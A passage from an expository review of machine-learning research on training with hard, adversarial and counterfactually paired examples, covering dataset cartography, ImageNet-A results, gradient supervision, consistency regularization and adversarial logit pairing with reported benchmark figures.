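The randomized study found a loss on ordinary questions after one round, and the twenty-round study found a gain on expert-written statements. The number of rounds could explain part of the difference. Writers who discover that the model they are trying to fool handles numbers badly can keep asking about numbers until the model is retrained on those questions. The questions then stop earning a bonus, and the writers have to find another weakness. Wallace and colleagues saw signs of this in the grammar of the statements, which grew steadily more complex only in the group whose model kept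 improving.

Retraining cannot be the whole explanation, because twenty rounds of writing against a model that was never retrained also gave better results than twenty rounds without a model. The amount of writing about each passage may matter too. In the randomized study, the BERT training sets had about three questions per passage, so even people writing without a model had plenty left to ask. Wallace and colleagues collected roughly 700 usable statements per passage. People who write that many without a model are likely to repeat themselves, so the variety encouraged by writing against one would be more valuable. Neither study tested this directly.

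The two studies also used different tests. The expert statements were difficult and concerned passages the models had trained on, whereas the twelve outside datasets in the randomized study had different passages and styles of question. When Wallace and colleagues used outside tests, the advantage they had found disappeared too. Adversarial writing can teach a model more about the material people wrote about, or about a skill they attacked, but neither study found a general improvement on data from elsewhere.

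A firm conclusion is difficult because the studies also differ in other ways. One used question answering and the other used inference. Wallace and colleagues also had at least three people label every statement and discarded those without strong agreement, which would have removed many of the errors that selection introduces. They call for similar experiments on other tasks and with many more passages. The models in these studies date from 2018 to 2020 and are far weaker than today's, so the sizes of the gains and losses may not hold for current models.

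### Choosing hard examples from data that already exists

Collecting new examples is expensive, and any large dataset already contains some that are harder than others. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, found the hard ones by watching a model learn. After each complete pass through the training data, they recorded the probability that RoBERTa gave to the correct label of every example. With k passes and probabilities p₁ to pₖ, they computed two numbers for each example:

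confidence = (p₁ + … + pₖ) / k

variability = √( [ (p₁ − confidence)² + … + (pₖ − confidence)² ] / k )

Confidence is the average probability, and variability is its standard deviation. Three invented examples show how they separate different cases:

| Example | Probability of the correct label after each pass | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy to learn** | 0.90, 0.94, 0.96, 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
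| **Ambiguous** | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| **Hard to learn** | 0.04, 0.10, 0.06, 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

An example is "ambiguous" here if the model keeps changing its answer, even if people find the example clear. One comes from WinoGrande, a dataset in which a model fills a gap with one of two names. In this example, Kayla dated many more people at once than Betty because one of them was in an exclusive relationship, and the model must choose which. The answer is Betty, but the sentence gives a model few word associations to guess from.

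Most examples in the datasets were easy to learn. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new models on only a third of each dataset, chosen in different ways, and tested them both on ordinary data and under distribution shift:

| Training data | WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge (shifted) | SNLI | NLI Diagnostics (shifted) | QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everything** | 79.7% | 86.0% | 92.0% | 61.8% | 93.7% | 81.7% |
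| **A random third** | 73.3% | 85.6% | 91.3% | 60.4% | 92.7% | 78.3% |
| **The hardest third to learn** | 77.9% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 62.0% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| **The most ambiguous third** | 78.7% | 87.6% | 92.2% | 63.5% | 93.8% | 83.9% |

Training on the ambiguous third gave the best result on all three shifted tests, about two points above training on the full dataset on each. On ordinary data, it matched the full dataset for SNLI and QNLI and scored one point lower on WinoGrande. The last column shows results on passages to which Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence, so training on the ambiguous examples also helped against one kind of constructed example. Training on the third of WinoGrande that was easiest for the model gave 69.4% on ordinary data and 83.9% on the shifted test, worse than a random third on both.

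This method avoids some of the problems of model-in-the-loop writing. The examples come from the original dataset, so nobody has changed their style to beat a model. But the method saves no computation at first, because a developer must train a model on the full dataset before selecting examples.

Training only on hard examples failed when there were few of them. Models trained on the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, or less, did no better than guessing, even after several restarts. Random samples of the same size still worked, even very small ones. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples fixed this, and the model was then more accurate on ordinary data than one trained on a random sample. Too many easy examples lowered accuracy again. The easy examples seem to help the model start learning. These results are another reason to mix hard examples into ordinary data instead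 of training on them alone.

The examples with the lowest confidence need different treatment because many are mislabeled. In one WinoGrande example, Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy, but the recorded answer to who was careless is Amy. A model that learns the task well will keep being marked wrong on this example.

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested the connection by reversing the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande examples, all of them easy. After retraining, the model's confidence on these examples dropped sharply. A simple classifier could pick them out from confidence alone, and the researchers applied it to the original data. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 examples in WinoGrande and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI. When two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the recorded labels, 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples were mislabelled or unclear, compared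 with 13% of the others. For SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

The hardest third of a dataset can still be useful because these errors make up only a small part of it. In SNLI, the flagged examples are about 3% of the whole dataset, or at most 9% of the hardest third. A developer could therefore favour ambiguous examples, keep most of the hard ones and have a person check those with the lowest confidence. Deleting the flagged examples from WinoGrande made little difference to accuracy, as expected with so few of them.

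### What raised accuracy on ImageNet-A

For images, the best-known collection of hard natural examples is a test set. Accuracy on ImageNet-A has risen from about 2% to almost 90%, yet developers achieved this without training on images selected for being hard in the same way. The following scores show the main steps:

| Model | Main training data | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **DenseNet-121** | ImageNet | About 2% |
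| **ResNet-152** | ImageNet | 6.1% |
| **ResNeXt-101** | ImageNet | 10.2% |
| **ResNet-152 with Res2Net blocks** | ImageNet | 22.4% |
| **DeiT-base, a vision transformer** | ImageNet | 28.2% |
| **ResNeXt-101, same design as above** | About 1 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 45.4% |
| **Largest ResNeXt-101** | About 1 billion Instagram images, then ImageNet | 61.0% |
| **SigLIP 2** | Images with text | 84.6% |
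| **DINOv3** | Images without labels | 86.9% |
| **Xray** | Social media images and videos with text | 88.9% |
| **Perception Encoder** | Billions of images with text, plus videos | 89.0% |

The last four scores come from *Xray-Visual Models* (2026). They are for linear probes, in which the trained network stays fixed and only a final linear layer learns the ImageNet classes. In the earlier models, the whole network learned the classes, so the scores are not perfectly comparable, but differences in method are unlikely to explain a rise of this size. Perception Encoder's score is close to the 90% estimated for people and to its own 89.3% on ordinary ImageNet images. In 2019, the best model trained on Instagram images was about 25 points less accurate on ImageNet-A than on ordinary images.

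Better network designs produced some of the early gains. Hendrycks and colleagues found that changing the building blocks of ResNet-152 raised its accuracy from 6.1% to 22.4% with the same training data. Transformers later did better, though one of them, DeiT, also used strong data augmentation.

*Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) provides the clearest evidence for the effect of data. It compares two networks of identical design, one trained only on ImageNet and the other first trained on about a billion Instagram images with noisy labels taken from the site. Training on the Instagram images raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 2.9 points, from 79.3% to 82.2%, and on ImageNet-A by 35.2 points. A plausible reason is that a billion photographs include many objects in unusual places, such as stingrays on a beach, without anyone having to look for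 them. Making the network larger raised ImageNet-A accuracy further, from 45.4% to 61.0%.

*Perception Encoder* (2025) describes training a network on 2.3 billion captioned images. In each step, the network receives a large batch of images and captions and learns to match each image with its own caption. A larger batch is more likely to contain wrong captions that almost fit, which makes the matching harder. Doubling the batch to about 64,000 pairs raised ordinary ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points and the average over six tests, including ImageNet-A, by 1.1 points. However, it also doubled the number of examples the network saw, so the harder matching may explain only part of the improvement.

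Other steps brought similar gains. Training on larger images at the end added 1.4 points to the same average, and random crops, flips and changes of brightness and colour added 0.7. Further training on up to 17 million videos with machine-written captions added 1.6 points on ImageNet-A itself. The rise had many causes, most of them ways of learning more from a large and varied collection. ImageNet-A's photographs come from public websites, so some may also be in such collections, which would inflate the later scores.

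Training directly on the hard images was much less successful in the one simple test of it. Hendrycks and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A and continued training it on 80% of the collection. It still scored below 2% on the remaining 20%. The experiment was small and used an old network, and 80% of ImageNet-A is only 6,000 images, or about 30 per class. The photographs are hard for many different reasons, so 30 pictures of dragonflies may have little in common with the next hard one. A larger collection might work better, but the known way to reach high accuracy was broad training on ordinary images.

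Broad training does not replace training against attacks. Orhan also attacked the two identically designed networks with projected gradient descent. After ten steps, the network trained on Instagram images still classified 34.4% of the altered images correctly, while the ImageNet network classified none correctly. After fifty steps with the same limit on perturbation size, the Instagram network's accuracy fell to 0.1%. An adversarially trained network classified 47.9% correctly under the same fifty-step attack, although its accuracy on unaltered images was only 65.3%.

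## What is lost when paired examples are shuffled together?

Shuffling keeps every example in the training data but loses the information about which ones are paired. An ordinary loss doesn't use the fact that one review, for example, is an edited copy of another. Teney and colleagues argue that a model should also learn from these pairings. When they added this to training on the shuffled examples, scores rose by about one to five points on three tasks, and results on a fourth were mixed.

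### A sum without partners

Teney and colleagues object when developers generate adversarial or edited examples, mix them with the original data and shuffle the result. A label gives the right answer for one input, but a pair of similar inputs with different labels also indicates which change to the input should change the answer. Shuffling loses this information because the data no longer record which examples were paired.

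Suppose that A and B are negative film reviews, and that A′ and B′ are versions of them that an editor has made positive. The ordinary loss, apart from a constant factor, is

total loss = L(A) + L(A′) + L(B) + L(B′)

where L(A) is the loss on review A with its own label. Someone who wrongly paired A with B′ and B with A′ would get the same four terms and the same total. The parameters that minimise this sum therefore cannot depend on the pairing. To use the pairs, a developer needs terms that take two examples at once, such as D(A, A′) + D(B, B′), because these generally change when the partners change.

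When paired examples are shuffled, the information about which ones belong together goes unused but remains in the data. An edited review shares most of its words with the original, so a search for similar texts would probably recover most of the pairs.

The order of the examples can still have a small effect, because a training program updates the model after every batch. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared shuffled batches with batches that kept each original together with its edits, using the same ordinary loss for four language models on two tasks. Keeping them together raised average accuracy on data from other sources in seven of the eight comparisons, but by less than one point in six of those seven. A likely reason is that the words an original shares with its edit push the model in opposite directions, so their effects partly cancel within a single update.

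Arjovsky and colleagues made a similar objection in 2019 about whole groups of examples. The handwritten digits in the NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions. MNIST, the popular version, was shuffled so that its training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers, which hid the patterns that hold for every writer. In the 2019 paper's coloured digits, colour matched the label more often in one training set than in the other, while shape was equally reliable in both. Comparing the two sets shows that colour is the unstable cue, but pooling them hides this and makes colour look like the better cue.

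A companion paper, *Unshuffling Data for Improved Generalization* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020), gives a theoretical reason why more data cannot replace this knowledge. An ordinary training set shows only how often inputs and labels occur together, and these frequencies alone cannot separate a spurious correlation from a reliable one, however many examples there are. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as a record of how the data were collected. The paper's method trains on several groups of examples and favours patterns that hold in all of them. As expected, groups chosen at random brought no benefit.

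### Editing a review until its label changes

The text pairs in these experiments come from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019). Crowdworkers edited existing texts for this dataset, rather than writing questions as in the randomized study Kaushik later led. Each edit had to make a given new label correct, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. The original and edited texts form a counterfactual pair, meaning two examples that differ as little as possible in content but have different correct labels.

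One negative review calls a film a pile of "steaming poo" and asks for the director's address to get five dollars back. In the edited version, which Teney and colleagues reproduce, the film is a pile of "amazingness" and the writer wants to send a thank-you note. Other editors put praise in sarcastic quotation marks or changed a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

For the film data, Kaushik and colleagues sampled 2,500 reviews from IMDb, half positive and half negative, after leaving out the longest fifth. Two workers edited each review. The researchers read all the results, rejected about 2% and randomly kept one edited version of each review. This gave 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

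More than one small edit can usually reverse a review's label. When the researchers compared two editors' changes to the same review, they found that, on average, both editors had changed only 25.5% of the places that either had changed. This overlap fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. A pair therefore shows one way to change the label, and its exact content depends on the editor.

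The second dataset covers natural language inference, the same three-label task as Adversarial NLI. For each of the two other labels, workers edited the statement in one version and the text in another, so every original example has four edited versions. In one example, the text describes students in a lecture hall, and the statement says that they are indoors, which follows from the text. An editor changed the statement to say that they are on the soccer field, which contradicts the text. Three other workers checked each edit, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The training set contains 6,664 edited examples.

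Workers took about five minutes to edit a review and about four to edit an inference example. They received 65 cents per edit, and the two datasets cost $10,778 in total.

### What mixing the edits in achieved

Training on shuffled pairs keeps some of the benefit of the edits. Suppose 80 of 100 reviews of romantic films are positive. If an editor reverses the sentiment of every review but keeps the genre, the combined 200 reviews contain 100 positive and 100 negative ones. The genre then no longer predicts the label, even if the training program has no record of which reviews are paired.

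Kaushik and colleagues saw this happen in a linear model that scores a review by its words. When trained on only the original reviews, the model treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. When trained on only the edited reviews, it learned similar associations from the reversed labels. These associations disappeared when it was trained on both sets together.

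They also trained models on different amounts of data and tested them on original and edited reviews:

| Training data | Linear model, original reviews | Linear model, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1,707 originals** | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| **1,707 edited versions** | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| **Both, about 3,400 in all** | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
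| **3,400 originals** | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| **19,000 originals** | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| **19,000 originals plus the edits** | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The third and fourth rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same amount of data. Replacing half of the originals with edited versions raised accuracy on edited reviews by 33 points for the linear model and 9 for BERT, and lowered each model's accuracy on original reviews by less than two points. Training on 1,707 originals and their edits improved accuracy on edited reviews more than training on 19,000 originals did.

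Training on the mixed data also improved accuracy on reviews and messages that nobody had edited. With equal amounts of training data, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter messages and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of model and these three sources, the mixed data did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

In the inference task, each text or statement that the editors left unchanged appears with several labels, so a model has to compare the text with the statement. BERT scored 44.6% on examples with edited texts after training on about 8,300 originals, and 64.6% after training on the same number of mixed original and edited examples. On the ordinary test, it scored lower with the mixture (73.5%) than with the originals (77.8%). Part of that loss may come from no longer using a shortcut, which is to predict the label from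 the statement alone. A simpler network given only the statements scored 60.2% on the ordinary test after training on originals, but 44.0% after training on the mixture. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.7%.

Later researchers found cases in which counterfactual data helped less or did harm. In the 2019 experiments, however, plain mixing brought a large gain, so a method that uses the pairing has to be compared with mixing as well as with training on the originals alone.

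### Supervising the gradient

Teney and colleagues keep the ordinary loss on all original and edited examples and add a term for each pair. Their method, gradient supervision, penalises a model when its input gradient does not point along the difference between the two examples in the pair. The input gradient g is the rate at which the model's score for a class, rather than its loss, changes with each input number. For text, these numbers represent the words.

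Let x₋ be the negative member of a pair and x₊ the positive one. The difference between them is

d = x₊ − x₋

and the added term is

gradient-supervision loss = 1 − (g · d) / (‖g‖ × ‖d‖)

where g · d = g₁d₁ + … + gₙdₙ and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The loss is 0 if they are the same, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The difference must run from the negative example to the positive one, because the gradient points towards higher scores.

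The training program minimises

ordinary loss + λ × gradient-supervision loss

where the developer chooses λ, the weight of the added term. If there are more than two classes, the program applies the term only to the score of a class that is correct for one member of the pair.

The argument for this loss uses the same straight-line approximation as the fast gradient sign method. Close to x₋, the model's score f is roughly

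f(x₊) ≈ f(x₋) + g · d

The labels differ, so the score should change a lot between the two points. For a gradient of a given length, g · d is largest when the gradient points along d. Teney and colleagues consider the approximation reasonable because counterfactual partners lie close together.

This argument is incomplete, because the ordinary loss already makes g · d large. If a model gives x₋ a low score and x₊ a high one, the score must rise between them. Gradient supervision adds the division by ‖g‖. A model can satisfy the ordinary loss and still be highly sensitive to features that the two examples share. That sensitivity lengthens the gradient without adding to g · d, so the cosine falls and the penalty rises. Gradient supervision therefore discourages the model from using features the editor left unchanged.

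The penalty for a pair discourages the model from using features that the two examples share, which is useful if the editor left only irrelevant features unchanged. But if an editor reverses a review by changing one of two opinions that matter, the penalty also discourages the model from using the other opinion. Many pairs with different edits would reduce this problem.

Gradient supervision adds two backward passes through the network for each batch, because the program has to compute the input gradient and then how that gradient depends on the parameters. Adversarial training with a seven-step attack needs seven extra gradient computations, so gradient supervision takes less computation, not counting the work of making the edits.

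An older method also trained a model on the difference between two versions of a review. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, highlighted the passages that justified each review's label. A program deleted one passage at a time to produce weaker versions, and a linear classifier had to score the full review more confidently than each weaker version. With the largest training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. A weaker version has no clear label, so it was useful only in comparison with the full review, and the researchers could not simply have mixed it into the training data.

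### Two reviews of a romantic film

A small example shows what the extra term can add. Describe each review by two numbers. The first is 1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and the second is 1 for a romance and −1 for a horror film. A negative review of a romance is then (−1, 1), and its edited, positive partner is (1, 1). Two linear models fit this pair equally well:

| | Weights (1, 1), bias −1 | Weights (1, 0), bias 0 |
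|---|---|---|
| **Score for the negative romance review, (−1, 1)** | −1 | −1 |
| **Score for the positive romance review, (1, 1)** | 1 | 1 |
| **Gradient-supervision loss** | 0.29 | 0 |
| **Score for a positive horror review, (1, −1)** | −1 (wrong) | 1 (right) |

The bias is a number that the model adds to every score. Each partner gets the same score from both models, so any ordinary loss on the pair is also the same for both. The difference between the partners is (2, 0), and the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. The loss that compares the two is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. For the first model, the cosine is 2 / (√2 × 2) = 0.71, which gives a loss of 0.29. For the second, it is 1, which gives a loss of 0. The second model, unlike the first, ignores the genre and gets the horror review right.

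Ordinary training would probably find the second model anyway. Its boundary between positive and negative is 1 away from both reviews, while the first model's boundary is only 0.71 away. The distance from the boundary to the nearest example is called the margin, and the second model has the largest margin possible for this pair. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if a linear model can classify all the data correctly, gradient descent on such a model with the usual logistic loss approaches, from any starting point, the direction with the largest margin. It does so very slowly, and other training algorithms can favour other directions.

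The pairing matters when the spurious feature predicts the label in the rest of the data. If we add a mildly positive review of a romance, (0.2, 1), and a mildly negative review of a horror film, (−0.2, −1), the model with the largest margin now has weights of about (1.67, 0.67) and a bias of 0. It classifies all four reviews correctly, but it now uses genre because that puts the two mild reviews further from the boundary. As a result, it misclassifies a mildly positive horror review, (0.3, −1), as negative, with a score of 0.3 × 1.67 − 0.67 = −0.17.

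Weights of (1, 0) also classify all four training reviews correctly, though with a smaller margin, and they get the mildly positive horror review right. The gradient-supervision loss on the pair is 0.07 for the model that uses the genre and 0 for the one that does not. As the weights grow, the ordinary loss can approach zero for either model, but the combined loss can do so only if the weight on the genre becomes negligible relative to the other weight. If the data doesn't record that the first two reviews are a pair, training can't include the gradient-supervision loss that favors ignoring the genre.

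### Results on reviews, photographs and inference

Teney and colleagues tested the method on the film reviews, the inference data and COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. Some of these objects often appear together, so a model may predict a person whenever it detects a dining table. To create counterfactual pairs, the researchers matched photographs with copies in which an image-generating network had removed an object and filled in the gap. Each copy keeps all of the original's labels except the one for the missing object.

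The table compares training on originals alone, plain mixing, and mixing with gradient supervision. The last column uses gradient supervision with random pairs instead of true pairs. The COCO scores are mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks photos that contain an object above those that don't. The other scores are accuracy.

| Test | No edits | Mixing | Mixing plus gradient supervision | The same with random pairs |
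|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Film reviews, original** | 82.6% | 82.0% | 83.8% | 49.2% |
| **Film reviews, edited** | 55.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 52.0% |
| **Amazon reviews** | 78.6% | 80.8% | 81.6% | 47.4% |
| **Twitter messages** | 61.0% | 63.1% | 65.4% | 61.2% |
| **Yelp reviews** | 82.8% | 87.4% | 88.8% | 57.4% |
| **COCO, original** | 71.8% | 72.1% | 72.9% | 71.8% |
| **COCO, edited** | 58.1% | 64.0% | 65.2% | 63.9% |
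| **COCO, edited, with new combinations of objects** | 54.8% | 56.0% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| **Inference, original** | 42.0% | 39.1% | 44.4% | 40.4% |
| **Inference, edited** | 59.0% | 57.8% | 61.2% | 58.6% |
| **MNLI (inference from other sources)** | 46.0% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 45.7% |

Gradient supervision with true partners gave the best score on all eleven tests. On edited film reviews, however, mixing alone raised the score by 33.4 points, and gradient supervision added another 2.5. On edited COCO photographs, mixing added 5.9 points and gradient supervision another 1.2. On the hardest COCO test, which uses photographs with combinations of objects that never occurred in training, gradient supervision added more than mixing did (1.7 points against 1.2).

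In the inference task, plain mixing lowered accuracy on all three tests, but the model trained with gradient supervision scored 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than the one trained without edits.

The fourth task was visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture. Models that guess from the first words of a question do badly on the test set, VQA-CP, because those words go with different answers in training and testing. For about 7% of the training examples, the researchers had records of where people looked to answer the question. They masked those regions and relabeled the examples as having no correct answer.

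Teney and colleagues started from the method in *Unshuffling Data* and mixed in the masked examples. Gradient supervision then raised overall test accuracy from 46.0% to 46.8%. All the gain came from yes-or-no questions, which rose from 61.3% to 64.5%. Accuracy fell slightly on questions about numbers, from 15.6% to 15.3%, and on all other questions, from 46.0% to 45.9%. They warn that results on yes-or-no and number questions vary greatly, and that a model can score above 62% on them by guessing.

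They therefore trained a simpler model on only the other questions. Mixing raised its accuracy from 43.3% to 45.0%, and gradient supervision lowered it to 44.7%. On a version of the test that showed only the regions people had looked at, gradient supervision lowered accuracy from 40.6% to 38.3%. A model that had learned to rely on those regions should have done better there, so this result counts against the method.

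### How much of the gain comes from the pairs?

The random pairs test whether any constraint on the gradient would have worked as well. On COCO, they gave almost the same scores as plain mixing, so the improvement depended on pairing each example with its true partner.

For film reviews, random pairs reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing on both IMDb tests. This shows that wrong pairs can ruin a model, but not how much the right pairs help. The film model used λ = 20, so the added term had a large influence on training. Its classifier was linear, so its gradient points the same way for every review. The best direction under the added term is then the average of all the pair differences, after scaling each to the same length. That average points from negative to positive wording when the partners are true, but it is mostly noise when they are random, and a large λ forces the model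 to follow that noise. The inference model used λ = 0.01, which may be why random pairs did it little harm.

On MNLI, random pairs gave 45.7%, compared with 42.4% for mixing and 46.8% for true pairs. Random pairs thus achieved three-quarters of the gain that true pairs gave over mixing, but only about a quarter on the original inference test. Some of the benefit in this task seems to come from constraining the gradient in any way at all.

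The main results also lack error bars. The 2.5-point gain on edited film reviews is about 12 of 488 reviews. On a test of that size, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance alone. Each score is for an average of six copies of the model, which reduces the variation between training runs but not the effect of a small test set. Pure chance is less likely because the gains are in a consistent direction, and because gradient supervision also beat mixing in a further experiment that used less film-review data.

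A greater weakness is that the text models were simple. The film model used only the first 32 words or punctuation marks of a review and averaged the numbers that represented them, ignoring their order. Trained without edits, it scored 55.3% on edited reviews, while the BERT model that Kaushik and colleagues had trained on 1,707 originals scored 82.2%. With plain mixing, BERT scored 95.1%, higher than the film model did with gradient supervision. The inference model scored 42.0% on the original test, where guessing gives about 33% and BERT had scored 72.2%. When trained without edits, it also did much better on edited examples than on original ones. This is the reverse of BERT's result, and Teney and colleagues do not explain it.

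They acknowledged that their text experiments used simple models and little data, and left larger language models to future work. Qiu and colleagues later tried gradient supervision on BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and a smaller sentence model, with the same film and inference data and seven to ten training runs for each result. Average accuracy on data from other sources changed as follows:

| Model | Film reviews: mixing | Film reviews: gradient supervision | Inference: mixing | Inference: gradient supervision |
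|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | 86.3% | 86.6% | 52.7% | 54.2% |
| **RoBERTa** | 87.7% | 88.2% | 63.8% | 65.1% |
| **Sentence model** | 85.1% | 84.3% | 51.6% | 51.7% |
| **T5** | 88.1% | 86.2% | 63.7% | 63.2% |

Gradient supervision helped in five of the eight comparisons and hurt in three. Both methods averaged 72.4% over all eight. The largest gain was 1.5 points, and individual test scores often varied by one or two points between runs. For language models pretrained on large amounts of text, this loss adds little to mixing. All four models date from 2020 or earlier, so the result may not hold for today's much larger ones. The experiment also leaves open whether a different loss could make better use of the same pairs.

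### Examples that have no such partner

The objection to shuffling applies only to paired examples. Most hard natural examples, such as ImageNet-A's swimming alligator, are unpaired, so shuffling them separates no pairs. It can still hide which source or writer an example came from.

The altered panda does have a partner, but both images show a panda. Gradient supervision would be wrong for this pair because the model's answer should stay the same as one image changes into the other. Teney and colleagues cite three examples of mixing: the edited film reviews, free adversarial training and AdvProp. The last two use images altered by an attack. Teney and colleagues tested only pairs with different labels, so their experiments do not show what free adversarial training and AdvProp lose by ignoring the link between an image and its altered copy.

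A developer could create counterfactual partners for some natural photographs by removing the labelled object, as in the COCO experiment. This requires knowing where the object is. Li and colleagues' volunteers have already marked the labelled objects in ImageNet-A, so a program could remove the alligator and leave the water. The resulting pair would show the model which part of the picture justifies the label "alligator", but not how an alligator differs from a lynx or a fox squirrel, two of the labels that classifiers gave to such images.

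## Do methods that keep pairs together do better?

Methods that use the pairing usually do better than plain mixing. Most of the gains are between one and four points, but one method for resisting attacks gained about eleven. All of these methods depend on knowing whether the difference between the two examples in a pair changes the correct label. If a developer gets that wrong, the model learns wrong answers.

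A photograph and its altered copy form a label-preserving pair, meaning both have the same correct label, so the model should give the same output for both. It should give different outputs for a counterfactual pair, such as a film review and a version edited to change the correct label.

### Asking for the same output

Consistency regularization penalises a model for treating the two members of a label-preserving pair differently. For an original x and its altered copy x′, the training program minimises

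L(f(x), y) + λ × [distance between f(x) and f(x′)]

The label y appears only in the first term. Mixing would instead compare f(x′) with the label and never with f(x).

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compared the two methods mathematically for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d features:

y = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + noise

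The noise has mean zero and variance σ². There are N original examples, and each has one or more altered copies with the same y. The excess risk is the average squared difference between the trained model's predictions and those of the true weights, over all original and altered inputs. Its expected value is

with consistency regularization: (d − d_aug) × σ² / N

with mixing: (d − d_aug + d′) × σ² / N

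d_aug is the number of independent directions in which the alterations move the inputs. If they change 25 of 30 features independently and leave the other five unchanged, d_aug is 25. d′ measures how much noise mixing still picks up in those directions, and lies between 0 and d_aug. With d = 30, d_aug = 25, N = 50 and σ = 1, the excess risk is 5/50 = 0.1 with consistency regularization and between 0.1 and 0.6 with mixing.

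The theorem assumes a penalty so strong that partners must get the same prediction. In this example, that forces the weights of the 25 altered features to zero. Only five weights are left to estimate, and each adds σ²/N to the risk. Mixing leaves all 30 weights free. Each copy's label has the same noise as its original's, so the model can fit that noise using features that should not matter.

How much this hurts depends on how the copies are altered. If they reverse the sign of an irrelevant feature, the original and the copy push the feature's weight in opposite directions. These effects cancel, so mixing also gives it a weight of zero, and d′ is 0. If the copies double the feature instead, both push the weight in the same direction. With one irrelevant feature and one doubled copy per example, d′ is 0.9, close to its maximum of 1. Yang and colleagues simulated combinations of these two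 alterations, and the results matched the formulas.

The theorem also assumes that the true relation is linear, that the noise is independent and equally strong for every example, that the augmented data determine a unique set of weights, and that no alteration changes the correct answer. It applies to error on the training inputs, though Yang and colleagues say it extends to new inputs under standard conditions.

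Real alterations sometimes change the answer a little. A weaker penalty then works better because it lets the two outputs differ slightly. Mixing gives the altered copy a slightly wrong label, and in the linear case the resulting error remains no matter how many examples there are. Consistency regularization applies labels only to the originals, so with the best λ its error shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

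Yang and colleagues tested both methods on 10,000 training images from CIFAR-100. The alterations were ordinary ones, such as crops and flips, with no attacker involved. Each score is an average of five runs, with λ = 10 for consistency regularization:

| Alterations | Mixing | Consistency regularization |
|---|---|---|
| **1 copy per image** | 67.92% | 70.06% |
| **3 copies** | 69.04% | 70.77% |
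| **7 copies** | 69.25% | 70.74% |
| **15 copies** | 69.30% | 70.31% |
| **1 transformation per copy** | 68.56% | 70.66% |
| **2 transformations** | 69.32% | 70.65% |
| **5 transformations** | 69.97% | 70.01% |
| **10 transformations** | 69.66% | 68.95% |

Consistency regularization with one copy per image did better than mixing with fifteen. The advantage disappeared as the number of transformations grew, and after ten, mixing did better. Yang and colleagues believe that this much distortion changes what some images show, so the penalty pushes the model toward the same output for images that no longer have the same label. Results also depended on the strength of the penalty, λ. When mixing scored 69.4%, consistency regularization scored 70.6% with λ = 5, but less than 69% with λ = 1 or λ = 20.

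### Pairing an image with its attacked copy

Pairs can also be kept together in adversarial training, where the copies come from an attack. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, objected that ordinary adversarial training gives the network no signal that an altered panda photograph is closer to its original than to any other picture of a panda. Their objection was much like the one Teney and colleagues made two years later.

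A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty to the mixed loss for the distance between an image's logits and those of its altered copy. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, this raised accuracy under attack to 27.9%, from 3.9% with mixing alone. These attacks had to produce a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake. Accuracy under attack also rose from 93.2% to 96.4% on handwritten digits, and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

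A control experiment by Kannan and colleagues gave a reason for doubt. They applied the penalty to random pairs of unaltered images, most of which showed different classes. There is no reason for such images to have similar logits, yet the networks again appeared highly robust on the digits and house numbers. The researchers suspected that the penalty simply made the logits smaller and the network less confident. Penalising the size of the logits directly worked even better on the digits.

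The ImageNet result did not hold under stronger attacks. Kannan and colleagues had used attacks of up to ten steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran attacks of up to 1,000 steps on the network released with the method's code. When the attack aimed for a specific wrong class, the network's accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced that class 98.6% of the time. Accuracy was 0.1% when any wrong class counted as a success.

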